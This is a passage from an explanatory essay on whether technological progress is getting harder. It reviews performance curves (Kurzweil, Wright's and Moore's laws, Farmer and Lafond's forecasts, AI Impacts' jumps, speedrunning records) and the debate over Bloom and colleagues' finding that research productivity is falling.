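A programmer can easily write a simulation that includes both effects that make progress easier and effects that make it harder. Research projects might be random lists of tasks, some much longer than others, and each finished project might speed up old tasks and make new kinds possible. Such a program can produce steady exponential growth that turns into an explosion, even with a constant number of researchers. But its time steps don't correspond to any real unit of time, so a slowdown or explosion in the program could be a year or 100,000 years away. Running many random versions would show how often the chosen rules lead to explosions, but that frequency is weak evidence about the world unless the rules resemble real research.

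Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that such models are useful because building them makes people state their assumptions and shows how the outcome depends on them. He also describes how economists have picked assumptions to get an acceptable outcome. If knowledge grows in proportion to its own level raised to some power, a power above 1 means that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date in the future, and a power below 1 means that it started from zero at a finite date in the past. One pair of modellers rejected both outcomes as implausible, which left only a power of exactly 1, and that gives exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the present well even if something it omits would stop knowledge from becoming infinite. His objection is sound, so exponential growth in such a model is no evidence that real growth must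 be exponential.

Explosive growth in a model is equally poor evidence that difficulty is falling. Sandberg discusses models in which research uses equipment as well as people, and a growing economy builds more equipment. Suppose new technology depends on existing technology to the power 0.7 and on research equipment to the power 0.5. These powers sum to more than 1, so growth explodes even with a constant population. Each percentage improvement still takes more research effort than the one before, since β is 0.3, but equipment accumulates faster than difficulty rises.

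Even good data on research effort and productivity wouldn't settle some of these questions. In Jones's model, β is b × (1 − φ), so a β of 1 could mean that recipe values have an exponential tail and past research doesn't help, or that the tail is thinner and past research helps a lot. Counts of inventions can distinguish these cases, because patents per researcher should stay constant if φ is zero (and researchers don't duplicate one another's work) and rise if φ is positive. Jones cites evidence that patents per head of population were fairly stable from 1930 to 1990 and have risen since. This fits a φ of zero until 1990 and a positive φ afterwards, unless the rise comes from changes in patent law.

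## Performance curves and sudden jumps

Models of invention can produce almost any pattern of progress, depending on their assumptions. Records of the cost and performance of real technologies narrow the possibilities. A *performance curve* plots either measure against time or against the number of units produced so far. Forecasters can test a curve by extending it from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing the result with what happened next.

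### A century of computing

The best-known performance curve in support of accelerating progress is Kurzweil's plot of 49 calculators and computers. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a scale where a constant percentage improvement makes a straight line. The line bends upwards. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted this curve to the machines:

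log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, performance per dollar rose by 14.4 powers of ten over the twentieth century, and its growth rate increased by a factor of 3.4. Kurzweil extended the curve and concluded that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil describes the machines he chose as "famous", so his selection may have affected the shape of the curve. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested the acceleration more carefully, using six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed. Some measured performance alone and others performance per dollar. Each series included only machines that beat every earlier machine, and five of the six went back to the nineteenth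 century.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves in which the growth rate can rise, fall or stay constant as performance improves. These curves match the idea production function with constant research effort, and their shape parameter corresponds to β. The parameter was significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected exponential growth in favour of faster-than-exponential growth. A negative parameter implies infinite performance at a finite date. They estimated that date for each series, but the margins of error were too wide for the estimates to be meaningful.

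Other accelerating curves fitted about as well, including Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials with a single break between them. The pair scored slightly better than the first family in five of the six series on a measure that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. The choice of curve matters because, if effort was constant, continuous acceleration fits the Kurzweilian model, while one break followed by steady growth could also come from a key technology, as in the random model. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War.

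The data for these six series came from a 2006 compilation. For a while after 2001, performance per dollar kept improving at roughly the pace Kurzweil had reported. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites evidence that prices of Intel processors fell by 42% a year from 2004 to 2013 and their performance rose by 29% a year. If the price figure already accounts for better performance, as indexes of this kind often do, performance per dollar doubled about every 15 months. If it doesn't, the doubling time was about 10 months.

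Progress has been slower in graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and now do most AI work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling roughly every 21 months. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Kurzweil's fitted curve implies a nearly 800-fold improvement between 2016 and 2025.

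Other GPU data show a similar trend. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) tracked NVIDIA's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.67 years for calculations with 32-bit numbers and every 1.43 years with 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work. Launch prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply that performance per dollar doubled roughly every 2 to 2.5 years.

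The comparison with Kurzweil's curve is inexact because prices include NVIDIA's profit margin, which is high when demand for AI chips is strong, and because some of the gains come from computing with less precise numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise one popular estimate of GPU progress, "Huang's law", for mixing levels of precision, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. But even with generous allowances, a doubling time of around two years is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's curve, on which the doubling time was already a year in 2001 and was supposed to keep shrinking.

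### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasters mostly use two simple rules to extend performance curves. Under *Wright's law*, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. *Moore's law* was originally a forecast by Gordon Moore, later Intel's chief executive, about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production volume.

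*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 unbroken years of data on production and inflation-adjusted cost per unit. The researchers fitted each rule to the data up to a certain year, forecast the cost in later years and compared the forecast with the actual cost, a method called *hindcasting*. They repeated this for every possible starting year and horizon, and compared five of the rules on 37,745 forecast errors. They dropped the sixth, which combined time with cumulative production, because it fitted past data well but its forecasts had large and erratic errors.

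Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. When error is measured in powers of ten, its square root started at 0.16 to 0.19 for all five rules and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the rules.

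The two rules performed so similarly because production and cost both tended to change exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that this makes the rules equivalent. For example, if a technology's cumulative production doubles every three years and its cost falls by about 10% a year, then its cost falls by about 26% with every doubling of production. Either rule fits this record equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms the overlap using later forecasts, in which the two rules nearly always erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

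Wright's law and Moore's law have different implications for difficulty, though. In the example, halving the cost takes about 2.3 doublings of cumulative production, or roughly a fivefold increase. If production is a good proxy for research effort, Wright's law is a fruit-tree model with a β of about 2.3. Moore's law implies nothing about difficulty because it has no effort term.

Production is a rough proxy at best. Larger factories have lower unit costs even if nobody learns anything, and a growing market attracts more research. Another rule in the test, proposed by C. Goddard, attributes falling costs entirely to the scale of annual production. Its forecasts were worse at short horizons but not far behind overall, which suggests that scale explains a good part of the pattern. Falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell better.

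A better test would need technologies whose production did not grow exponentially. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of the Second World War which indicates that higher demand did lower prices, although Wright's law and a simple time trend predicted roughly equally well in that study. Solar power may provide the next test. If solar and wind kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12–15 under Wright's law with plausible growth scenarios.

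### A random walk with drift

A forecast of this kind needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating Moore's law as a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs fall. In an ordinary trend model, the cost soon returns to the trend line after a bad year, but in a random walk the effects of shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 20%, every later forecast starts from the higher level.

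If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is nearly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the drift. With 33 years of data, the second term is only 3% of the first at a horizon of one year, but about half of it at 17 years. Farmer and Lafond found that real shocks tend to be followed by shocks in the same direction, which makes forecast errors larger, so they added a correlation term.

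They applied the method to the price of solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The drift was −0.10 a year and the standard deviation of the yearly changes was 0.15. For 2023, ten years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. With independent shocks, the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54 on the log scale, and the correlation term raises it to 0.73. Two standard deviations either way means dividing or multiplying the median by 4.3. The same calculation for other years gives:

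| Year | Median forecast, 2013 dollars per watt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02–1.18 |

For 2030, the top of the interval is about 60 times the bottom, and there is still a 5% chance that modules will cost more than in 2013. The forecast has done well so far. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical module cost of $0.26 per watt in 2023 (in 2020 dollars), which is close to the forecast's median.

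One success could be luck, but Farmer and Lafond also made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if the difficulty of improving these technologies was growing faster than the effort put into them. This is only a hint, because there were few long series to test it on.

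These results bear on the random model. If a technology's underlying rate of progress kept changing unpredictably, older data would be misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would be the most accurate. Farmer and Lafond instead found that forecast errors shrank as they used more history, up to 16 years in their main comparison, by roughly the amount expected if the underlying rate were constant.

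The yearly steps are unpredictable, as in the random model, but they vary around an average that usually persists for decades. That average differs greatly between technologies. The log cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year for transistors, 0.10 for solar modules and 0.02 for milk. In Hall's technium, these averages correspond to the slope of the ground, which is much steeper in some directions than in others.

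The sample makes progress look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for studying how technologies improve, but the results don't measure how often technologies fail to improve. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so forecasts for them are less certain.

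A steady trend can end even if the individual parts are no harder to improve than before. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the costs of solar and wind power into components, using data from more than 60 countries. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a larger share of the total, so the cost of wind power should level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

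This resembles the simulations in which a product's slowest-improving component eventually determines its rate of improvement. It also shows why extrapolating the total cost of wind power would give too optimistic a forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer checked their result by leaving out the latest data and forecasting them, and the forecasts were statistically consistent with the actual data.

### Jumps worth decades of progress

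Cost databases are badly suited to finding sudden jumps. They only include technologies that have been produced continuously for many years, and a completely new product has no earlier costs to compare. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that wanted to know whether AI might advance suddenly, looked for jumps in a broader set of 38 measures of progress, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It last updated its results in 2021.

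AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The airspeed record had been rising by about 16 miles per hour each year. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat that trend by about 300 miles per hour, which is 19 years of progress at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts found ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a century in at least one measure, and 53 events with smaller or less certain jumps. Some events affected several measures, so there were 88 jumps in total. Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one jump, and 12 had a robust one of more than a century.

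Argon flashes, for example, use explosives to heat argon gas until it glows, and they raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by about 1,000 years' worth of earlier progress. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth. But AI Impacts found no clear advance in the cost of that energy, so the size of a jump can depend on which feature of a technology one measures.

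Converting jumps into years also exaggerates those that follow a period of little progress. Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic with a military payload. The first intercontinental missile, at about 10,000 knots, counts as a jump of only about 500 years, because ships and aircraft had been getting faster for some time.

The assumed shape of the earlier trend matters just as much. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth was already accelerating along a hyperbola. An analyst who assumes acceleration will therefore find fewer jumps in the same data.

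Sparse data can create jumps too. AI Impacts found four jumps of more than a century's progress in book production, the last two after the invention of the printing press. But the figures came at intervals of 50 or 100 years, so several decades of rapid growth could look like a single jump. The change in trend is more convincing than the size of the jumps. Before the press, the number of books doubled every 104 years, and afterwards every 43.

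Such changes in trend are better evidence for the random model than isolated jumps. After an isolated jump, progress may continue at the old rate, so the next advance is no easier than before. When the rate changes, a new method may have made a whole series of advances easier. After the Fairey Delta 2, the airspeed record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, eight times as fast as before. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year around the discovery of a new material in 1987. However, both fields may have attracted more money and researchers at the same time, which could have sped up progress without making advances any easier.

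AI Impacts deliberately looked at trends that it thought might contain a jump, and it had offered a bounty for suggestions, so its results don't show that about half of all technologies see one. It describes the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. A random sample of ordinary products would probably contain far fewer jumps.

Even in this sample, several famous breakthroughs caused no jump of more than ten years. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, a neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, also did not cause one in error rates, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare. The ratings of the best chess programs rose between 1984 and 2018 without such a jump.

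The chess result counts against one plausible account of where jumps occur. The Kurzweil Library's *Thinking quantitatively about technological progress* (2011) suggests that jumps are common in software, where one good idea can be worth about a decade of hardware progress, and rarer in products with many interacting parts, such as cars. Chess programs are one of its examples of jumpy progress. However, the ratings AI Impacts used reflect improvements in both software and hardware, so perhaps moderate jumps in the software averaged out.

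### Records in games and machine learning

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible under agreed rules. Their records are useful for studying progress because they are numerous and have exact times and dates. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) analysed 1,731 world records in 25 categories and found that successive improvements shrink according to a power law. In their fitted curve for a typical category, the first improvement cuts the record time by about 12% and the tenth by about 0.7%.

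The curve is steep enough that endless improvements would add up to a finite total, which makes sense because no player can finish a game in zero time. In Kortum's search model, by contrast, records become rarer but each one improves on the last by the same percentage on average. Speedrunning therefore looks more like a search with a definite limit.

Erdil and Sevilla used the pattern to forecast records eight weeks ahead. Their average squared relative error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for always predicting no change. Most of the remaining error came from a few large improvements that none of their methods predicted. In a few categories, slow progress suddenly became fast, but no category appeared to have more than one such break.

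Erdil and Sevilla also applied the method to 435 machine-learning benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), which had 1,552 improvements up to November 2021. The power law again beat a forecast of no change. But no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, too few to tell whether gains shrank along a power law or exponentially. They concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. The data stop in 2021, so they are of little use for judging more recent AI progress.

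Shrinking improvements fit the fruit-tree model, but they can also have other causes. A score on a benchmark can't exceed 100%, so improvements must eventually shrink even if researchers could keep making better systems just as easily. When scores near the limit, researchers usually write a harder test, and progress on the new test may be fast. The records also count improvements rather than hours of work. If a game became more popular, thousands of players might be competing to cut the last few seconds, and each improvement would have become harder by even more than the power law suggests.

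### The missing effort term

All these records measure the speed of progress and leave out the effort behind it. In the idea production function with λ at 1, the required effort is proportional to the growth rate multiplied by A^β. On Kurzweil's curve, the growth rate rose 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, while A, performance per dollar, rose by 14.4 powers of ten. For any assumed β, this gives the increase in effort that would have produced the curve:

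| Assumed β | Difficulty of each percentage improvement | Increase in effort needed, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Rises | about 2,600-fold |
| 0.1 | Rises | about 94-fold |
| 0 | Constant | 3.4-fold |
| −0.037 | Falls | None |

A 2,600-fold increase over a century is only about 8% a year, and very few people were designing calculating machines in 1900. Kurzweil's data therefore fit his own account and a fruit-tree model with fast-growing effort equally well.

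A flattening curve is just as ambiguous. The Kurzweil Library points out that sales of a technology level off once most buyers have it, so firms have less reason to improve it, even if further improvements are no harder than before.

Priorities can have the same effect within a single product. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of NVIDIA's chips doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit calculations over the period they studied, but only every 2.05 to 3.79 years for 64-bit calculations, which scientists use when they need high precision. As demand for AI chips grew, NVIDIA made 64-bit performance a lower priority, and its engineers worked mostly on other things. Someone who saw only the 64-bit series might mistake this shift in priorities for a sign that chips had become much harder to improve.

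## Research effort compared with results

Performance curves leave out research effort. Bloom and colleagues included it by dividing growth by research effort for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. This ratio, called research productivity, fell in almost every case. Their paper circulated in 2017 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It is the main empirical argument for the fruit-tree model, and critics have disputed its units, data and interpretation.

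### Counting effort

Firms and governments usually report how much they spend on research, but spending rises with pay even if nobody hires more researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For example, a laboratory that spends $10 million when a graduate earns $50,000 has 200 effective researchers. If it later spends $40 million and graduates earn $100,000, it has 400, so its effort has doubled while its spending has quadrupled.

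Dividing research spending by wages counts equipment as the number of researchers its price would have hired. It also partly corrects for talent. If a field grows by hiring less able people at lower pay, its spending rises by less than its headcount.

### Computer chips

For chips, the result is transistor density, and the effort is research spending by the industry's main firms. Density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a continuously compounded growth rate of ln(2)/2, or about 35% a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, or by about 6.8% a year. Density grew at a steady rate, so research productivity must have fallen as fast as effort rose.

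With λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as A grows:

β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before, which compounds to an 18-fold increase over 21.5 doublings.

Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with λ = 0.75, to allow for duplicated work. Research productivity in chips then falls by 5.1% a year, and β drops to about 0.15. The ratio of λ to β is about 5 either way, because it equals the growth rate of density divided by the growth rate of effort. The chip record therefore gives a good estimate of how much progress a given increase in effort will produce, but it can't separate duplication from rising difficulty.

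### Crops, medicine and firms

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, NBER's summary of the paper. Bloom and colleagues counted research on each crop in two ways, first including only work on seeds, then adding work on crop protection, such as pesticides. Research productivity fell for all four crops by the first count and for three by the second. The exception was cotton, where it rose by 1.3% a year. That gives a β of −0.9, the only result in the study that fits the Kurzweilian model.

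For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured results as the years of life saved per 100,000 people by falling death rates from a disease. They divided this by the number of research publications on the disease, or by the number that reported clinical trials. For cancer, the years of life saved per clinical trial publication fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

The choice of count matters a great deal here. Between 1975 and 2006, publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold and those reporting trials rose 14-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 by one count and 4.8 by the other. If λ is 0.75, productivity per publication rises slightly. It also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first and harder later. Deaths from cancer also depend on smoking and screening,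 so these are the least reliable of the case studies. (New drugs per unit of research spending also became rarer, by about 3.5% a year.)

Bloom and colleagues then studied firms listed on American stock markets, because chips and crops might be unusual. They compared each firm's growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker with its research spending since 1980. They used sales and employment because a firm that becomes more productive usually expands, while competition for workers keeps its output per worker close to that of other firms. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year, averaged over all the samples. At that rate, a firm needs 15 times as many researchers to grow as fast as it did 30 years earlier.

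Among firms with three decades of data, 12% had rising research productivity by the sales measure, and only about 4% had roughly constant productivity. The results hardly changed when Bloom and colleagues included firms with shrinking sales and treated their growth as 1% a year. But young firms often grow fast and then slow down as they fill their markets, regardless of their research, and one firm's sales growth can come at a rival's expense. The rate at which firms' research productivity falls is therefore a poor guide to how quickly technological progress gets harder.

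The 2017 version of the paper gives these estimates:

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn (seeds only / with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans (same counts) | 1969–2009 | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton (same counts) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat (same counts) | 1969–2009 | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |
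| Cancer (per publication / per trial) | 1975–2006 | −0.6% / −5.7% | – |
| Breast cancer (same counts) | 1975–2006 | −6.1% / −10.1% | – |
| Heart disease (same counts) | 1968–2011 | −3.7% / −7.2% | – |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |

### The whole economy

For the United States as a whole, the result is measured by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which are mostly research and development but also include software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and TFP growth slowed by a factor of a little under two. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, mostly because effort rose. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the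 same rate.

Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but the decline was uneven. In the 1990s, TFP growth recovered faster than research effort rose, so research productivity went up slightly.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. This is because β measures how much harder research gets each time the technology doubles. Chip density doubled every two years, while TFP, growing at about 1.5% a year, takes 46 years to double. Each doubling of density makes the next percentage improvement about 15% harder, while each doubling of TFP makes it more than ten times harder. At these values, and with λ at 1, doubling all the research ever done would produce about five doublings of chip density but raise TFP by only 22%. Bloom and colleagues think research productivity fell so fast for chips because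 firms rapidly hired more researchers to meet demand for better computers from many industries.

The gap between the two values partly reflects the choice of units. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. If doubling transistor density made a chip only 7% more useful, usefulness would grow a tenth as fast as density, and the same data would give a β of 2 instead of 0.2. Such a change of units alters the size of β but not its sign, so comparing its size across technologies can mislead.

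The economy's β also reflects the spread of research across more products, which a single product's β leaves out. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, and later 2,000 researchers work on 200. If each product, still with ten researchers, improves as fast as before, the economy uses twice the research effort for the same growth rate. Several economists proposed models of this kind in the late 1990s. If they were right, measured research productivity would fall across the whole economy even if no product had become harder to improve.

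Bloom and colleagues studied single products mainly to test whether a growing range of products explains the economy's high β. If that were the whole explanation, research effort per product would have stayed constant, but it rose 18-fold in chips and substantially for most crops. A growing range of products therefore can't be the complete explanation, though it may still account for some of the high β.

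### New categories of technology

Case studies of existing products can't show whether new technologies keep creating areas where progress is easier. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that an economist studying computing a century earlier would have looked at mechanical gears or relays. Studying how hard gears were to improve would have taught the economist nothing about transistors, which nobody could foresee. Nicholas Bloom himself said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the open question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

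Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole economy. They take the extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. If new products had stayed equally easy to invent, the 23-fold increase in research would have made the economy grow about 23 times as fast, but growth slowed a little.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, in which all of the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products while a constant number kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. They consider this unlikely because no growth model they know of explains why a growing population would keep the number of researchers on new products fixed, especially if that work remained so productive. But they have no count of researchers by type of work. A milder version, in which the search for new product categories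 received a shrinking share of research, is easier to believe because large firms have reasons to favour their existing products. In that case, the economy's β would be too high as a measure of how hard it is to open new fields.

In Hall's technium, the case studies measure the slope inside known valleys, while the economy-wide figures average over both known and new valleys. These averages suggest that since the 1930s, new valleys have not appeared often enough to keep research productivity from falling.

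### The choice of units

The economist Brad DeLong asked in Equitable Growth's comment why constant percentages should be the benchmark. He also finds it unsurprising that new inventions add less to well-being now that people are so much richer.

Guzey and colleagues show how much the definition of an idea matters for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the yearly increase in transistors per chip grew more than a millionfold. If an idea is whatever adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

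They also object that Bloom and colleagues change units between cases. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life, and life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years. They measure agricultural progress in percentage growth, although yields have risen by a roughly steady number of bushels. If a researcher always picks the unit in which past progress looks steady, the output of ideas is constant by construction, and research productivity depends only on the number of researchers.

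In a September 2021 reply, which Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards in countries like the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They add that linear growth strengthens their case, because if even linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

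This reply is convincing for crops and the whole economy. Guzey and colleagues' own graphs show that crop yields and American TFP have risen by roughly equal amounts each year, while research effort rose considerably. Each extra bushel or point of TFP therefore took more research, with cotton a possible exception. Progress in these areas got harder whether one counts in percentages or in absolute amounts. The choice of unit reverses the answer only for chips, the best-known example in the paper.

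The objection about switching units rules out comparisons between cases, since a 6% annual fall in research productivity for cancer and a similar fall for corn concern different kinds of advance. But a single case can still show that an advance of a stated size got harder.

### The chip data

Guzey and colleagues also argue that the 18-fold rise in chip research could be an artefact. They show that four adjustments would be enough to reverse it:

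| Adjustment | Increase in effort that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 18-fold |
| Leave out research by chip firms on things other than semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume half of semiconductor research now concerns other uses, such as sensors and solar cells | 4-fold |
| Assume the typical researcher has a quarter as many ideas, because the most talented people moved into software | None |
| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make each idea twice as hard to produce | Halved |

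The evidence for these adjustments is uneven. Bloom and colleagues made the first one as a check and got a β of about 0.14. The adjustment for other uses rests on an assumed figure and would lower β to about 0.09, so β stays positive with either adjustment.

The largest adjustment is for talent. Guzey and colleagues assume that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th. They base the effect on a long-term study of mathematically gifted young people, in which the top quarter of a percent were about six times as likely to earn a patent as people just inside the top one percent. But patents depend on career choices as well as ability, and nobody has shown that chip firms lost talent on this scale.

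Bloom and colleagues say that wages already correct for lost talent. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average man with a four-year degree. Guzey and colleagues are right that wages are too imprecise a measure of exceptional people's ability, so the count of effective researchers probably overstates the growth in effort when a field loses its most talented researchers.

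Bureaucracy, rather than harder ideas, may explain why each improvement takes more researchers. Unlike the other adjustments, this one does not call the fall in research productivity into question. If bureaucracy is the cause, reforming firms could reverse some of the fall. If the remaining ideas were simply hard, better tools or more researchers could not reverse it.

Guzey and colleagues do not believe the reversed figure either, calling it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed to double density stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues also question whether as many researchers of equal quality worked on chips in 2005 as in 1975. Both sides therefore agree that chips got harder to improve in percentage terms, and a β between 0.1 and 0.2 is a fair reading of the evidence.

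### TFP as a measure of technology

The figures for the whole economy have a bigger problem, because TFP also moves for reasons unrelated to technology. Guzey and colleagues note that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. Recessions, regulation and badly allocated capital can all push TFP down while technology improves.

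TFP also misses free products. In 2012 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stopped printing after 244 years, and readers turned to Wikipedia, which has over 60 times as many articles. Sales of *Britannica* had counted towards national output, but Wikipedia adds almost nothing to it.

Guzey and colleagues ask readers to imagine earning $200,000 a year and choosing between giving up the internet and giving up half their salary. Someone who would give up the money gains at least $100,000 a year from the internet, and official statistics mostly miss this gain. If everyone would make the same choice, the internet has in effect doubled incomes over about 30 years, which adds 2.3 percentage points to yearly growth.

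Even this generous correction leaves research productivity falling. For productivity to match its 1930s level, growth in the 2000s would have to be 41 times the official rate. But the correction lowers β considerably. If unmeasured gains had added 2.3 percentage points to growth in every year since the 1930s, true growth would have averaged about 3.8% instead of 1.5%. Effort grew by 4.3% a year, so β would be about 1.1, a third of the published 3.4. The economy-wide data are therefore good evidence that β is positive but poor evidence that it is as high as 3.4.

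Timing is another difficulty. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers working that year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over a long period before losing value.

A fixed delay between research and results would not affect the trend much. If results take 20 years to appear and effort grows by 4.3% a year, dividing results by current effort makes research look about 2.4 times less productive than it is, but this factor is the same every year, so the rate of decline does not change. The trend is affected more when old advances lose value. When pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, breeders have to find a new source of resistance just to keep yields where they are. As the stock of knowledge grows, such maintenance can take up a larger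 share of research, and growth per researcher falls even if breeders find new traits as easily as before. On the definition used here, a further gain in yield has still become harder, but this is because old advances lose value, which the fruit-tree model leaves out.

### Rising difficulty without stagnation

In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, Crawford accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense. But he argues that people also get better at finding them, by working more efficiently and putting in more total effort. He thinks the balance between the two explains only part of the slowdown of the past 50 years. Growth has accelerated over the long run, which suggests to him that people's ability to find ideas has usually grown faster than the difficulty of finding them.

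In the idea production function, with λ at 1 and β at 3.4, effort growing by 4.3% a year produces long-run TFP growth of about 1.3% a year. If the growth of effort slowed to 2%, TFP growth would eventually fall to 0.6%. Progress slows only in the second case, although difficulty rises in both. Bloom and colleagues say that slower growth in research inputs may have contributed to the weak productivity growth of the 15 years before their paper.

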